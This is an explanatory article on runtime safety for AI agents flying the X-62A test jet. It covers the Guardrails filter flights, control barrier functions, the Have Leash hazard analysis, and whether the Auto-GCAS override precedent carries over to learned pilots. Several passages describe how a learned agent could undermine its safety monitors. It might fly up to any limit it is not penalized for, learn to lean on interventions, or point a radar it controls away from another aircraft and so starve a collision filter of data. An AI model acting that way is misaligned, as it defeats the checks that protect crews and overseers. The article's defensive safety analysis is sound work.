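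An infrared sensor also has trouble measuring distance. It is passive, meaning it detects heat without sending out a signal. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* explains that this makes it hard for the target to know it is being tracked, and that radio jamming has no effect. But the sensor directly measures only the direction to the target. If the X-62 flies straight at a constant speed, a target 10 miles away can produce the same sequence of directions as one 20 miles away that is moving twice as fast relative to the X-62.

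The X-62 can distinguish a near target from a distant one by maneuvering. If it moves a mile to one side, the direction to a stationary target 10 miles ahead shifts by about 5.7 degrees, compared with 2.9 degrees for one 20 miles ahead. The agent's flying therefore affects how much information it gets about the target, which wasn't true when the target reported its position. Lockheed Martin says the infrared data were classified and doesn't explain how its system estimated distance.

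Sensor errors are also a safety risk. If the data places the other jet farther away than it is, an agent could break the separation rule while appearing to follow it. The War Zone reports that the safety trips include code to help avoid midair collisions, but if that code relies on the same sensor data, it could make the same mistake, and the safety pilot would have to catch it. He usually has more time to do so in an intercept than in a dogfight, because the aircraft start much farther apart. HAVE HEAT therefore introduced a real sensor in an easier setting than the 2023 dogfights. None of the published accounts describes an agent dogfighting a crewed aircraft using only the X-62's own sensors.

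The Test Pilot School ran a second project that April, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which included tests of safety rules meant to keep agents within limits set by the user. The school is also adding a PhantomStrike radar to the X-62. Kohler expected engineers to finish the installation, ground tests and a few flights by the end of 2026, with more demanding tests in early 2027. A radar measures distance directly, but one in the nose covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, so an agent in a dogfight could still lose track of its opponent by turning away.

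## Can a safety system correct an agent's commands instead of switching it off?

It can, at least for some limits. In September 2024, a safety filter aboard the X-62 kept the jet above an altitude floor, below a ceiling and on one side of a line on the map while a human pilot deliberately tried to cross them. But the closest published test with a learned agent is a simulation of the X-62.

Engineers want a filter like this because a safety trip disconnects the agent. In a test, that ends the test point, and the crew has to recover the jet and set up again. In service, it would end the task. If an agent pulled slightly too hard in a dogfight, the trip would disconnect it in the middle of its turn, and an aircraft without a crew would have no safety pilot to take over. Engineers could avoid trips by keeping the agent well away from the limits, but then it couldn't use all of the aircraft's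 performance.

A filter could also cover altitude and airspace boundaries, which the safety pilot and the control room now have to watch.

### How Guardrails finds the safe region

The filter in the 2024 flights was Guardrails, which Singletary and colleagues tested with the Air Force Test Pilot School. An earlier version stopped a small quadrotor drone flying at more than 100 kilometers per hour before it crossed a virtual wall. Engineers must give Guardrails a model of the aircraft, a safety function and a backup maneuver.

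The safety function, h, measures the margin to a limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, h is the aircraft's height above the floor. For a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, Guardrails converts the distance to the boundary into the time the aircraft would take to reach it. When several limits apply, h is the smallest margin.

The backup maneuver is a level 180-degree turn, in whichever direction is shorter. It suits both kinds of limit because it holds altitude while taking the aircraft away from the geofence. At bank angle φ and speed V, the radius of the turn is

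R = V² / (g·tan φ)

At 400 knots and 60 degrees of bank, the turn needs 2 g, has a radius of about 8,200 feet and takes 38 seconds. A jet flying straight at a geofence would therefore have to start the turn at least 8,200 feet away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank.

This is why a positive margin now isn't enough. Guardrails simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the worst margin anywhere along the path. Suppose the jet is descending through 19,700 feet toward a floor at 18,700. It has 1,000 feet to spare, but if the simulated recovery bottoms out at 19,200 feet, the worst margin is only 500 feet. The safe set is all the states from which the aircraft completes the simulated turn without exceeding the limits.

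### How it blends two commands

Where a switching system would wait until the worst margin ran out, Guardrails mixes the two commands in proportions that change gradually:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup

λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

Here h is the worst margin along the simulated turn, and β is a constant that engineers choose. The backup controller's share of the command, λ, is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set.

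Suppose β·h is 0.69, so λ is 0.5. The pilot pushes the stick forward to command 0 g, and the backup controller commands 2 g to stop the descent. The blended command is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 g. With the wings level, 1 g roughly maintains the current descent. As the jet gets closer to the floor, λ rises, the blended command exceeds 1 g, and the nose comes up.

| β·h | Backup's share, λ | Blend of 0 g from the pilot and 2 g from the backup |
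|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 g |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.2 g |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 g |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2 g |

Guardrails blends roll-rate commands in the same way. At the edge of the safe set, the aircraft receives only the backup command, and the set is defined so that a backup turn started there stays within the limits. If the real aircraft behaves like the model, it can reach the edge but not cross it, whatever the pilot does.

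Hobbs and colleagues mention this kind of gradual mixing as a way to stop a switching system from jumping back and forth between controllers. Singletary and colleagues prove that the mixture is safe.

Guardrails enforces the load-factor limits separately, by cutting off any command above the maximum or below the minimum.

### Pilots against the filter

Between September 9 and 20, 2024, the X-62 made five flights with Guardrails and completed 14 test points. The pilots had instructions to try to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues believe these were the first flights of a filter of this mathematical family on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

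| Limits | What the pilot did | What the jet did |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 feet and ceiling at 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Stayed between them, but moved up and down near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled toward it for about 25 seconds | Turned parallel to the boundary and stayed there |
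| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, with the nose about 5 degrees down | Banked to about 60 degrees and raised its nose |
| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Tried to break the limits repeatedly, in one test over 10 minutes | Stayed clear of the geofence and floor, with slight load overshoots |

The pilot didn't always keep much control. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the stick always had some effect. In the geofence test, λ was close to 1 while the pilot tried to roll toward the boundary, so Guardrails acted almost like a switching system. But it returned control automatically when the pilot turned away, whereas after a switching system trips, the crew has to re-engage the experimental system.

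The combined tests were the hardest because the limits can conflict. In one of them, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it parallel to the geofence. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 g, so at the 4 g limit only about 0.04 g would be left to accelerate the jet upward. If the jet had been descending toward the floor in that bank, it would have had to roll out before it could climb properly, and rolling out would have widened its turn toward the geofence. Guardrails has to start early enough to stay within both limits, which is a good reason to check all the limits along a single simulated path.

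Because the filter was unproven, it made sense to test it with a floor about 16,000 feet above the desert, where a failure would have broken a rule without endangering anyone.

### Overshoots, oscillation and early activation

Singletary and colleagues report a "100% success rate" on the 14 test points, although the measured load factor went slightly past its limits. Guardrails capped the command correctly, but its model assumes that the load factor approaches the commanded value and never passes it. The real jet's response is more complicated, and the load factor overshot the command.

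Engineers could fix this overshoot by capping the command a little lower, or by using a better model to predict load factor. An overshoot of a fraction of a g didn't matter with a 4 g limit on an F-16, but if engineers set the filter's limit right next to a safety trip, it could cause the disconnection the filter is meant to prevent.

The blend caused the oscillation. While the pilot held the jet against an altitude limit, λ kept rising and falling. Near the floor, a higher λ pulls the jet up, which increases the margin and gives the pilot more control, and the pilot's command then takes the jet back down. The cycle can continue because a change in load factor takes time to affect height, since it must first bend the flight path.

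A steeper rise in λ or a stronger backup maneuver would reduce the oscillation, but either would leave the pilot with less control near the limit. Singletary and colleagues chose to accept mild oscillation. A learned agent aiming the gun might do better with less control and a steadier aircraft.

Guardrails also began to act relatively far above the floor. The exponential formula makes some of this hard to avoid, because λ fades slowly with distance. The value of β isn't public, but if the backup's share reached one-half at a margin of 600 feet, it would already be 10 percent at 2,000 feet, the middle of the 4,000-foot band between the floor and ceiling. With a larger β, the backup would intervene later and take over more suddenly.

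### What the safety guarantee depends on

The proof applies to a simplified model that treats the jet as a single point always flying exactly where its nose is pointing, and leaves out wind and changes in speed. Singletary and colleagues argue that similar filters have worked on drones and walking robots despite even simpler models. That is reasonable evidence that a filter can tolerate an imperfect model, but how much error is acceptable depends on the vehicle and the limit the filter enforces.

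In the 38-second turn described above, a 60-knot wind blowing toward the geofence would carry the jet about 1,900 feet closer by the time it was flying parallel to the fence. Guardrails keeps recalculating from the jet's actual position, so it corrects for drift that has already happened but doesn't allow for drift still to come. Engineers would need to add a buffer or include the wind in the simulation.

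Speed is probably the more serious omission. The jet lost speed rapidly in some of the tests, and Guardrails didn't control the throttle. A wing's maximum lift falls with the square of speed, so a jet that loses 30 percent of its speed loses about half of its available load factor. It might then be unable to finish a backup turn that was possible when Guardrails simulated it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch angle to prevent these losses.

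The half-turn also assumes that the aircraft can keep flying away from the boundary afterward. This assumption holds for the single straight geofence in the published formula. In a closed test area, the aircraft would eventually reach another side, so the backup maneuver would have to end in something like a circle.

Guardrails didn't deal with other aircraft. It lists collision avoidance as future work, and avoiding collisions would require a different backup maneuver and a reliable estimate of where the other aircraft is going.

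A human gave the commands in every flight. Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for AI pilots too, and their proof doesn't depend on who is flying. A pilot trying to break the limits may even be a harsher test than an agent trying to respect them. But a pilot can feel the filter changing the commands and understands why. An agent trained without the filter would find that the jet responded to its commands in an unfamiliar way, and it could keep repeating the same command or fly badly for the rest of the fight. The filter might keep the aircraft safe in either case, but these flights don't show whether the agent would still be useful.

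Singletary is also the co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology for commercial use. An Air Force research grant paid for the work. The article plots and openly discusses the overshoots and oscillations, which makes it more informative than most accounts of the X-62. A test by people with no stake in Guardrails would still be valuable, especially if they chose the maneuvers.

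### Filters that make the smallest possible change

Guardrails is an unusual member of a family of filters that use control barrier functions. A control barrier function is a safety margin with a special property: wherever the aircraft is in the safe set, some available command can keep the margin from shrinking too fast. A common version of the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a constant. If γ is 0.1 per second and h is a distance, the aircraft may approach the limit at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet away, but only 50 feet per second when it is 500 feet away. The permitted speed falls to zero at the limit, so an aircraft that obeys the rule never crosses it.

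Most filters in this family build this rule into the optimization described earlier, which picks the permitted command closest to the agent's. If the agent's command satisfies the rule, the filter does not change it.

Guardrails doesn't make that distinction, because λ depends on the aircraft's position and motion, not on whether the pilot's latest command is safe. By the published formula, Guardrails can therefore briefly weaken a good correction. Suppose the jet is near the floor, an optimization-based filter requires at least 1 g, and Guardrails has λ at 0.5 with a backup command of 2 g. If the agent commands 0 g, both filters produce 1 g. If the agent commands 3 g to climb away, the optimization-based filter passes on all 3 g, while Guardrails averages the command with the backup and passes on 2.5 g. The effect fades as the jet moves away from the floor, and in the altitude test λ fell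 quickly when the pilot reversed course.

Blending is attractive because it takes less computing than an optimization-based filter, which must calculate how each possible command would change the margin. When the margin comes from a simulated backup maneuver, that requires calculating how the whole path would shift if the aircraft started from a slightly different state. With the eight variables in the Guardrails model, this adds 64 quantities to calculate along the path, while Guardrails needs only the path itself.

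An optimization can also fail to find any command that satisfies all its rules, for instance after a gust pushes the aircraft outside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise having a backup controller ready even with this kind of filter. They also note that setting γ, like setting β, means choosing between a gentle correction that starts early and an abrupt one that starts late.

### The simulation with a neural network

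*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* tested optimization-based filters in simulation. Two of its authors, Tamas Molnar and Aaron Ames, also worked on Guardrails.

The first design avoided another aircraft by speeding up and climbing, but it failed when approaching a geofence. It commanded the airplane to slow down and stop in midair, which would have satisfied the safety rule but is impossible for a fixed-wing airplane.

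The filter accounted only for how commands would immediately change the aircraft's velocity. Throttle and pitch have an immediate effect, but roll doesn't, because the aircraft has to bank before it starts to turn. The filter therefore never used roll and couldn't turn the aircraft. The mathematics was correct, but the margin the engineers had given it left out the most useful maneuver.

The improved design calculates the turn rate the aircraft needs to stay safe and reduces the safety margin whenever the actual turn rate differs. Since the bank angle determines the turn rate, roll commands now affect the margin, so the filter uses them. In a combined test, the simulated aircraft sped up, climbed and turned left to avoid another aircraft, then turned right to stay inside two geofence boundaries.

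The researchers also tried a simpler filter that sets a safe direction and speed and relies on the existing flight controls to achieve them. It also kept the aircraft safe, but it required larger control movements.

Finally, they connected the improved filter to a neural network flying a detailed simulation of the X-62 built from flight data. The network, trained with reinforcement learning to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, was flying toward another aircraft. The filter changed its commands enough to avoid a collision, even though the filter's own model was much simpler than the simulation's. This is the most direct published evidence that a filter can protect a learned agent on this aircraft.

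The test was also very limited. The network's task was to fly straight and level, so the filter had to correct a much simpler agent than one trained to dogfight. The researchers tested only collision avoidance, not the geofence, on the detailed model. The safety distance listed for the simulations is 30 meters (about 100 feet), while crews on the X-62 flights had to keep 1,000 feet. The filter also had exact information about the other aircraft, which flew at a constant velocity.

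The filter didn't guarantee that its commands were within the aircraft's abilities, either. The detailed simulation monitored angle of attack, load factor, control-surface movement and several other quantities, and stopped if any exceeded its limit. The researchers tuned the filter until their test case ran without stopping. In a different encounter on the real X-62, the same filter might command a maneuver that triggers a safety trip.

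They planned to solve this by simulating a backup maneuver that already respects the aircraft's limits, the method Guardrails uses. The learned agent flew only in simulation, though, and the Guardrails flights tested a real aircraft without one. The hypothetical flight test in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) would put a neural network in control of a real aircraft, with control barrier functions keeping the aircraft away from another jet and inside its airspace.

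### The safety rules in HAVE HOLIDAYS

The Test Pilot School may have come closer to this in April 2026. Kohler reports that HAVE HOLIDAYS, which ran alongside the infrared intercepts, tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by the user. The project also put a third-party company's agent on the X-62 and tested additional chips for processing sensor data. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, gives the same outline and says that operators set the limits.

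Such limits would differ from the safety trips, which protect the airframe and stay the same on every mission. A user might want to set a different altitude floor or airspace boundary for each flight, as the Guardrails team did. Kohler's account suggests that the rules ran on the X-62's mission computer, where engineers can change software without altering the F-16's own flight controls.

No public source explains how the rules work. They could correct commands as Guardrails does, reject unsafe ones or disconnect the agent. "Rules" could also mean restrictions inside the agent's own software, which would give less protection because a fault there could affect both the agent and its limits. The Air Force hasn't said whether HAVE HOLIDAYS used Guardrails or any other control barrier function.

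The Air Force hasn't published results either. A photo caption reproduced by The Aviationist mentions several test flights supporting the two April projects, but doesn't give the number for HAVE HOLIDAYS. The Air Force also doesn't say which limits the crews tested, whether the third-party agent was flying at the time, or whether the rules ever had to intervene.

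## How could these protections fail?

The X-62's protections are weakest where several of them depend on the same thing. If the aircraft has the wrong position for another jet, the agent and the collision-avoidance software can make the same mistake. Most of the protections also rely ultimately on the safety pilot, who may be surprised, distracted or unconscious.

The test teams have relied heavily on these protections. In The Debrief's *ACE Program*, Valpiani says the X-62's safety features let his team take "elevated technical risk" with learned agents.

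The 2022 hazard analysis by Hobbs and colleagues is the most detailed public study of what could go wrong. It analyzes a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, so it lists failures that engineers foresee rather than actual ones.

### The Have Leash analysis

In Have Leash, a neural network would fly either the X-62 or a Learjet that Calspan uses for similar experiments. It would approach a crewed lead aircraft and join it in formation.

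The researchers used systems-theoretic process analysis. Older methods focus on parts that break, but this one also covers human and management errors, and accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes that nobody involved would accept. Have Leash lists five: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. The analysis then identifies six hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss. They include flying too close to another aircraft, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and maneuvering too violently for the pilot or the airframe. Losing the test data is also a hazard, partly because a crew would have to repeat the same risks to replace it.

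The researchers then drew a diagram of everything that sends a command or a report. The network's command goes to a filter, which corrects any command that would cause a collision or take the aircraft across a geofence. A selector then passes either the filtered command or the safety pilot's command to the aircraft. When the aircraft reaches a limit, an envelope monitor (the safety trips on the X-62) switches the selector to the pilot. The pilot also backs up the filter and can take control at any time. The monitor, the filter and the pilot all work at the same time.

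For each signal in the diagram, the researchers asked how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, and each unsafe action leads to a requirement:

| Type | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when it shouldn't be | The filter sends a dangerous speed command | The filter uses feet per second and the selector uses knots | Both must use the same units |
| Withheld | The monitor doesn't switch control when the pilot demands it | The monitor has a fault | The monitor must report faults and switch to the pilot by default |
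| Mistimed | The filter's correction arrives too late | The calculation takes too long | The filter must finish with time to spare in each cycle |
| Wrongly sustained | The lead pilot talks on the radio for too long | The lead pilot misjudges what the wingman needs to know | Crews must agree on radio procedures before takeoff |

The most worrying of these failures is not switching control away from the AI when needed. In the Have Leash diagram, the pilot's demand for control goes through the envelope monitor, so one fault there could disable both the automatic trips and the pilot's override. The monitor therefore has to give the pilot control when it fails.

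Redundant computers also help, but only against faults they don't share. Hobbs and Li doubt that redundancy is the best remedy for AI, which can fail in unusual ways. Four identical copies of a network would all produce the same bad command, so voting among them would not catch the error.

Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as work in progress. Some of the requirements specify only "reasonable" performance. The researchers leave defining acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms for later, and they don't estimate how likely each failure is.

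### A collision that no trip would prevent

None of the published trip limits covers a midair collision. Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine that F-16s and F/A-18s had been in dozens of midair collisions over the past few decades.

In the September 2023 dogfights, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second. If they had been flying straight at each other at that point, they would have collided in

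2,000 / 1,760 ≈ 1.1 seconds

The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) gives typical times for a pilot to react to a possible collision, based on US Navy safety data. The last column shows how much closer two jets would get during each step at the 2023 speed.

| Step | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| See an object | 0.1 s | 180 ft |
| Recognize it as an aircraft | 1.0 s | 1,760 ft |
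| Realize that it is on a collision course | 5.0 s | 8,800 ft |
| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 s | 7,040 ft |
| Move the controls | 0.4 s | 700 ft |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 s | 3,520 ft |
| **Total** | **12.5 s** | **22,000 ft** |

A safety pilot in a planned dogfight already knows about the other jet, so he can skip some of the early steps. But the last two steps alone take 2.4 seconds, more than twice the time available. An F-16 probably responds faster than the table assumes, but that wouldn't be enough. Suppose it started pulling up from level flight at 2,000 feet, with its load factor increasing by 4 g per second to 5 g, as in an Auto-GCAS recovery. It would rise only about 30 feet before the jets met, less than its own length.

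The danger is also hard to see coming. An aircraft on a collision course appears almost motionless, and its apparent size doubles each time the distance halves. At a constant closing speed, it doubles between eight and four seconds before impact, again by two seconds, and again by one second. The FAA calls this accelerating growth the "blossom effect."

A human therefore can't be the last defense in a head-on pass. The pilots have to arrange the pass beforehand so that a late mistake can't cause a collision. For example, the jets could each fly at 600 miles per hour on parallel paths 2,000 feet apart. If the agent turned toward the other jet at 6.8 g, the load limit published in 2001, it would need about 4.5 seconds to reach that jet's path. If it began the turn less than four seconds before the pass, the other jet would be gone when it got there.

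A turn that began earlier could still cause a collision. With 2,000 feet between the paths, the safety pilot would have about 4.5 seconds. After allowing 2.4 seconds for the controls and the aircraft's response, he would have 2.1 seconds to notice the turn and decide what to do. With 1,000 feet between the paths, he would have only 0.7 seconds to notice and decide.

This example assumes that the other jet flies straight and that the agent reaches 6.8 g immediately. The published accounts don't give enough detail about the geometry of the real passes to repeat the calculation for them.

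General training rules from the U.S. Air Force (2022) also give pilots time to react by requiring distance. Pilots need at least five nautical miles of visibility for unrestricted air-to-air maneuvering, a distance that two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour would cover in about 17 seconds. Crewed aircraft must at first stay 1,000 feet above or below a remotely piloted aircraft's expected position, or five nautical miles to the side. They can reduce this to a 1,000-foot bubble only while they have both radio and visual contact. This rule wasn't written for the X-62, which has pilots aboard, but the same reasoning applies, that crews need more room when they are less certain where another aircraft is.

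Have Leash would reduce the danger further by having the lead aircraft fly a preplanned maneuver, and the team could use a simulated lead before a real one. The filter would also save the seconds a person needs to recognize a threat and choose a response, but it would still have to act early because the jet takes just as long to move out of the way.

Even with the filter, the aircraft would have no automatic protection against some dangers. One is jet wash, the disturbed air behind the lead aircraft, which can make a following aircraft lose control. The researchers suggest training the network to stay at least 50 feet from the lead's path over the past minute. The filter wouldn't enforce this distance, so the safety pilot would have to watch for jet wash.

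### Wrong position data

The network and the filter in Have Leash would rely on the same position reports. If the report on an aircraft approaching head-on at 600 miles per hour were half a second old, the aircraft would be 440 feet closer than it appeared. That is nearly half of the 1,000-foot separation that Shield AI gives for the X-62 flights. The filter could approve a dangerous command even though its calculation was correct.

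Hobbs and colleagues list 14 "common cause scenarios," conditions that could lead to one or more of the hazards. If the aircraft loses GPS, for instance, it could fly too close to another, leave its airspace, or be unable to carry out the test. Their requirements include measuring all parts of a position report at the same moment and checking that each report is plausible. If the wingman no longer knows where the lead is, it should alert the crews and follow a backup plan, such as holding its course or returning to base.

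A plausibility check works well against sudden errors. If the reported position jumps 1,000 feet in a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 10,000 feet per second, which the software can easily reject. A drift of 20 feet per second is harder to catch because each new report looks believable, yet the error reaches 1,000 feet in 50 seconds.

The researchers rely on the safety pilot to look out the window and compare what he sees with the instruments. This check is independent, but it helps more with avoiding another jet than with staying inside an invisible boundary. The control room in their diagram receives the aircraft's own position report, so it could have the same wrong information. A separate radar track from the ground would help, but the diagram doesn't include one.

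New sensors on the X-62 could provide another check. The jet can already carry an infrared sensor, and The Aviationist reports that the next upgrade will add the radar and a modern data network. Software could compare these sources and warn the crew when they disagree. But the Air Force's 2024 request for a radar described machine learning that would "directly control the sensors." An agent with that control could point the radar away from another aircraft and leave a collision filter without fresh data, so the filter needs at least one source of information that the agent can't redirect.

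### A sudden handover

After a trip, the safety pilot takes over the jet at whatever speed, attitude and flight path the agent left it in. Gray told The Air Current that this can be "disconcerting" and that a pilot has to "almost take a breath for a second." A one-second pause is fine when there is plenty of empty air around the jet, but in a head-on pass it would bring the two aircraft 1,760 feet closer together.

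The pilot also has to know when he is in control. Hobbs and colleagues consider a display that still shows the network flying after the monitor has disconnected it. The pilot might then wait for a correction that never comes. If the display instead showed the network as disconnected while it was still flying safely, he could take over unnecessarily. They require the monitor to report its status correctly and call for a contingency plan if it can't, but they don't work out the plan.

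They are more specific about the pilot's connection to the aircraft. The pilot would provide a backup command throughout the test, probably through two to four redundant paths, so that the selector always had one available. If the filter stopped sending commands, the selector would automatically switch to the pilot's.

Practice can make a handover less surprising. Have Leash would include tests in which a scripted controller replaces the network, so the crew could experience the filter and the trips while knowing in advance what the controller would command.

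### A distracted or unconscious pilot

A network could stay within all its limits and still exhaust the safety pilot with hard maneuvers. The pilot could also become disoriented, or so absorbed in the network's behavior that he stops watching for danger. Hobbs and colleagues would require safety pilots to assess their health before flying and to end a test if they suspect they are impaired, become distracted, or lose sight of the lead aircraft for too long.

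These rules work only if the pilot notices the problem, which a distracted pilot may not do and an unconscious pilot can't. The trips don't help an unconscious pilot much either, because they hand him control of the aircraft. If a trip fired at 10,000 feet above sea level with the jet 30 degrees nose-down at 500 knots, and the jet stayed on that path, it would hit a desert floor at 2,300 feet in about 18 seconds.

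A second person aboard helps only if that person can also fly. The test engineer in Have Leash could switch the network off, but this too would give control to the safety pilot. A lower load limit would make a blackout less likely but would restrict the agent. Auto-GCAS is the most direct remedy for a dive at the ground because it works without pilot input, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether it was active on these flights.

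### Safety systems that work against each other

The filter and the trip can both work as designed and together make a collision more likely. Suppose two jets are converging and the filter turns the X-62 sharply away. The load factor reaches 6.8 g and a trip fires. If nobody moves the stick, the F-16's normal control laws bring the load back toward 1 g, so the turn stops and the jet may continue toward the other aircraft.

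The trip overrides the filter in this conflict because it can disconnect it. That is usually the right priority, since an aircraft that has broken up or lost control can't avoid anything, and it resembles the "do no harm" rule that comes first in Auto-GCAS. But a fixed load limit can't take the other aircraft into account, and for a jet that can normally pull 9 g, a brief 7 g turn would be much less dangerous than a collision.

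Hobbs and colleagues would require the filter to avoid collisions without exceeding the monitor's limits, so that the two don't conflict. The filter also needs to stay a small margin inside those limits, because sensor noise can trip the monitor when the aircraft is near one.

With a buffer that caps the filter at 6 g instead of 6.8, the jet would need only about 7 percent more time to move the same distance sideways, ignoring the time it takes to build up g. It is harder to be sure that the filter will stay within all the other limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* reports that its filter needed tuning to do so even in a single simulated encounter.

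The safety pilot can also end a test unnecessarily by taking over while the filter is still working properly. This may happen if he doesn't know how close to a limit the filter normally lets the aircraft get. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend that crews review the limits of the filter and the monitor before every test.

Switching the filter back on can also be a problem. If the aircraft crossed a geofence or got too close to the lead while the filter was off, there might be no command that would satisfy the filter's rules. The researchers propose that the cockpit interface check for this and warn the crew before they switch the filter back on.

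## Does the Auto-GCAS precedent carry over to learned pilots?

The Auto-GCAS precedent partly carries over to learned pilots. The decision to override doesn't depend on who is flying, so engineers can replace the pilot with a learned agent and keep the same logic. But Auto-GCAS's record comes from flights with human pilots, who nearly always avoid the ground by themselves and can fly home after a recovery. Nobody has shown that learned agents can do the same, and in air combat the ground is only one of several hazards.

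### The argument from precedent

Engineers can't verify a human pilot the way they verify software. There is no complete specification to check a person against, and even a good pilot can pass out. The Air Force still lets people fly F-16s and relies on a simple system, Auto-GCAS, to override them at the last moment. By this argument, the same arrangement should also be acceptable for software that nobody can verify.

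Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with the Arizona save, then go straight to autonomous controllers. Hobbs and Li consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove how a neural network will behave. Skoog made the same connection in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). He said the safety system takes over from the mission "whether it's the pilot or it's an autonomous aircraft."

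The precedent also led directly to an industry standard, F3269, which the standards organization ASTM first published in 2017. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe how NASA adapted the fighter system to light aircraft and small drones, then added protection against other hazards. They report that the FAA called this work "the golden ring for certifying autonomy."

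In an appendix, the current version of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses ground collision avoidance as its example and calls the pilot the "unassured function." According to the appendix, a license is some evidence of a pilot's ability, but people can fail in ways it doesn't cover.

Nobody can prove that a human pilot is safe, but instructors and examiners watch pilots for years, and pilots don't want to die. Skoog argues that software can build up a record too. He compares it to a parent who holds a toddler's hand near the street and years later hands over the car keys. His team would put an aircraft through many hazardous situations, in simulation and in flight, until the data showed that it followed the rules as reliably as a person.

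The theorem behind runtime assurance applies unchanged to software pilots because it assumes nothing about the primary controller. Auto-GCAS's service record is harder to transfer because human pilots and Auto-GCAS produced it together.

### Several hazards at once

Auto-GCAS protects against one stationary hazard, the ground, with one recovery maneuver. Air combat adds other aircraft, airspace boundaries and weapons. Even the F-16's system for avoiding midair collisions chooses among nine maneuvers, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

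Skoog accepts that one monitor covering every hazard would be as hard to certify as the AI it monitors. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) therefore has a separate, simple monitor for each hazard. Each monitor estimates how bad the consequences would be if it didn't get control, and a selector called the "moral compass" gives control to the monitor with the worst estimate. A regulator or another authority decides how to weigh the consequences.

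Suppose hitting the ground scores 100 and leaving the permitted airspace scores 10. If a jet is diving toward the ground near the boundary, the ground monitor gets control because its hazard scores higher. The jet then pulls up straight ahead, which may take it across the boundary, a weakness Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge. An integrated system could choose a climbing turn that avoids both the ground and the boundary, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

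Ranking the hazards makes the choice predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen maneuver is safe. With five hazards, there are 2⁵ − 5 − 1 = 26 ways for two or more to occur together. Engineers can test the five monitors separately, but the selector has to make a reasonable choice in all 26 cases. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues warn in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) that additional monitoring can itself become difficult to verify. The approach works only if the safety system stays much simpler than the agent.

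Skoog has some evidence that the Auto-GCAS precedent can carry over. He said his team used the same code to avoid terrain, aircraft, obstacles and restricted airspace, and he thought they could add weather in less than four weeks. But the four-week figure is a developer's estimate, and the test aircraft in Hook and Skoog's slides is a drone weighing at most 115 pounds.

An enemy is a harder problem because he will try to defeat any backup maneuver. If the maneuver ends with the aircraft circling at a fixed height, the aircraft would be an easy target. Runtime assurance could therefore keep an agent from hitting the ground during a fight, but it couldn't ensure that the aircraft would survive. Auto-GCAS doesn't ensure that for human pilots either, so the precedent still applies, but it supports a narrower claim.

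### Rare rescues and routine corrections

The strongest objection concerns how often the safety system has to act. As a rough model,

crashes per hour = rescues needed per hour × chance that a rescue fails

The Air Force confirmed about 1.7 Auto-GCAS saves a year in a fleet of more than 600 equipped F-16s. If each jet flew 200 hours a year, that was one save in about 70,000 flight hours. If 2 percent of rescues fail, in line with the developers' 98 percent estimate, the fleet would have one crash from a failed rescue in about 3.5 million hours.

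If a learned agent needed rescuing once an hour, it would crash about once every 50 hours with the same safety system. The 2 percent figure is uncertain, but the agent would crash 70,000 times as often as the pilots whatever the true figure was. Most of the safety in the first case comes from the pilots, who rarely need the system.

A learned agent could need a system like Auto-GCAS often, because a tighter turn or a lower altitude can be an advantage in a dogfight. If the agent is rewarded only for winning, it has a reason to fly right up to any limit it isn't penalized for approaching. Human pilots are tempted to do the same, but their training and fear of hitting the ground help restrain them.

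Proponents reply that engineers can train the agent with the limits in place. Besides subtracting reward for violations, engineers can run the safety system during training to correct unsafe commands, a method called shielding. The agent then learns how the aircraft responds when the safety system intervenes, and engineers can subtract reward for each intervention so that the agent learns to trigger fewer.

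With shielding, an agent that isn't penalized for interventions may learn to rely on them, much as a pilot might use the Auto-GCAS arrowheads to judge how low he can go, but too large a penalty may make the agent avoid fighting. Hobbs and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers were still working out how best to include runtime assurance in training. They suggested measuring how long the backup is in control and how much it changes the commands. Those measurements would show whether training had reduced the agent's need for intervention.

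A learned agent also won't get annoyed by interruptions the way a pilot can, so its safety system can act earlier than Auto-GCAS does. In the 50-degree dive described earlier, starting the recovery two seconds sooner would leave another 1,160 feet of clearance.

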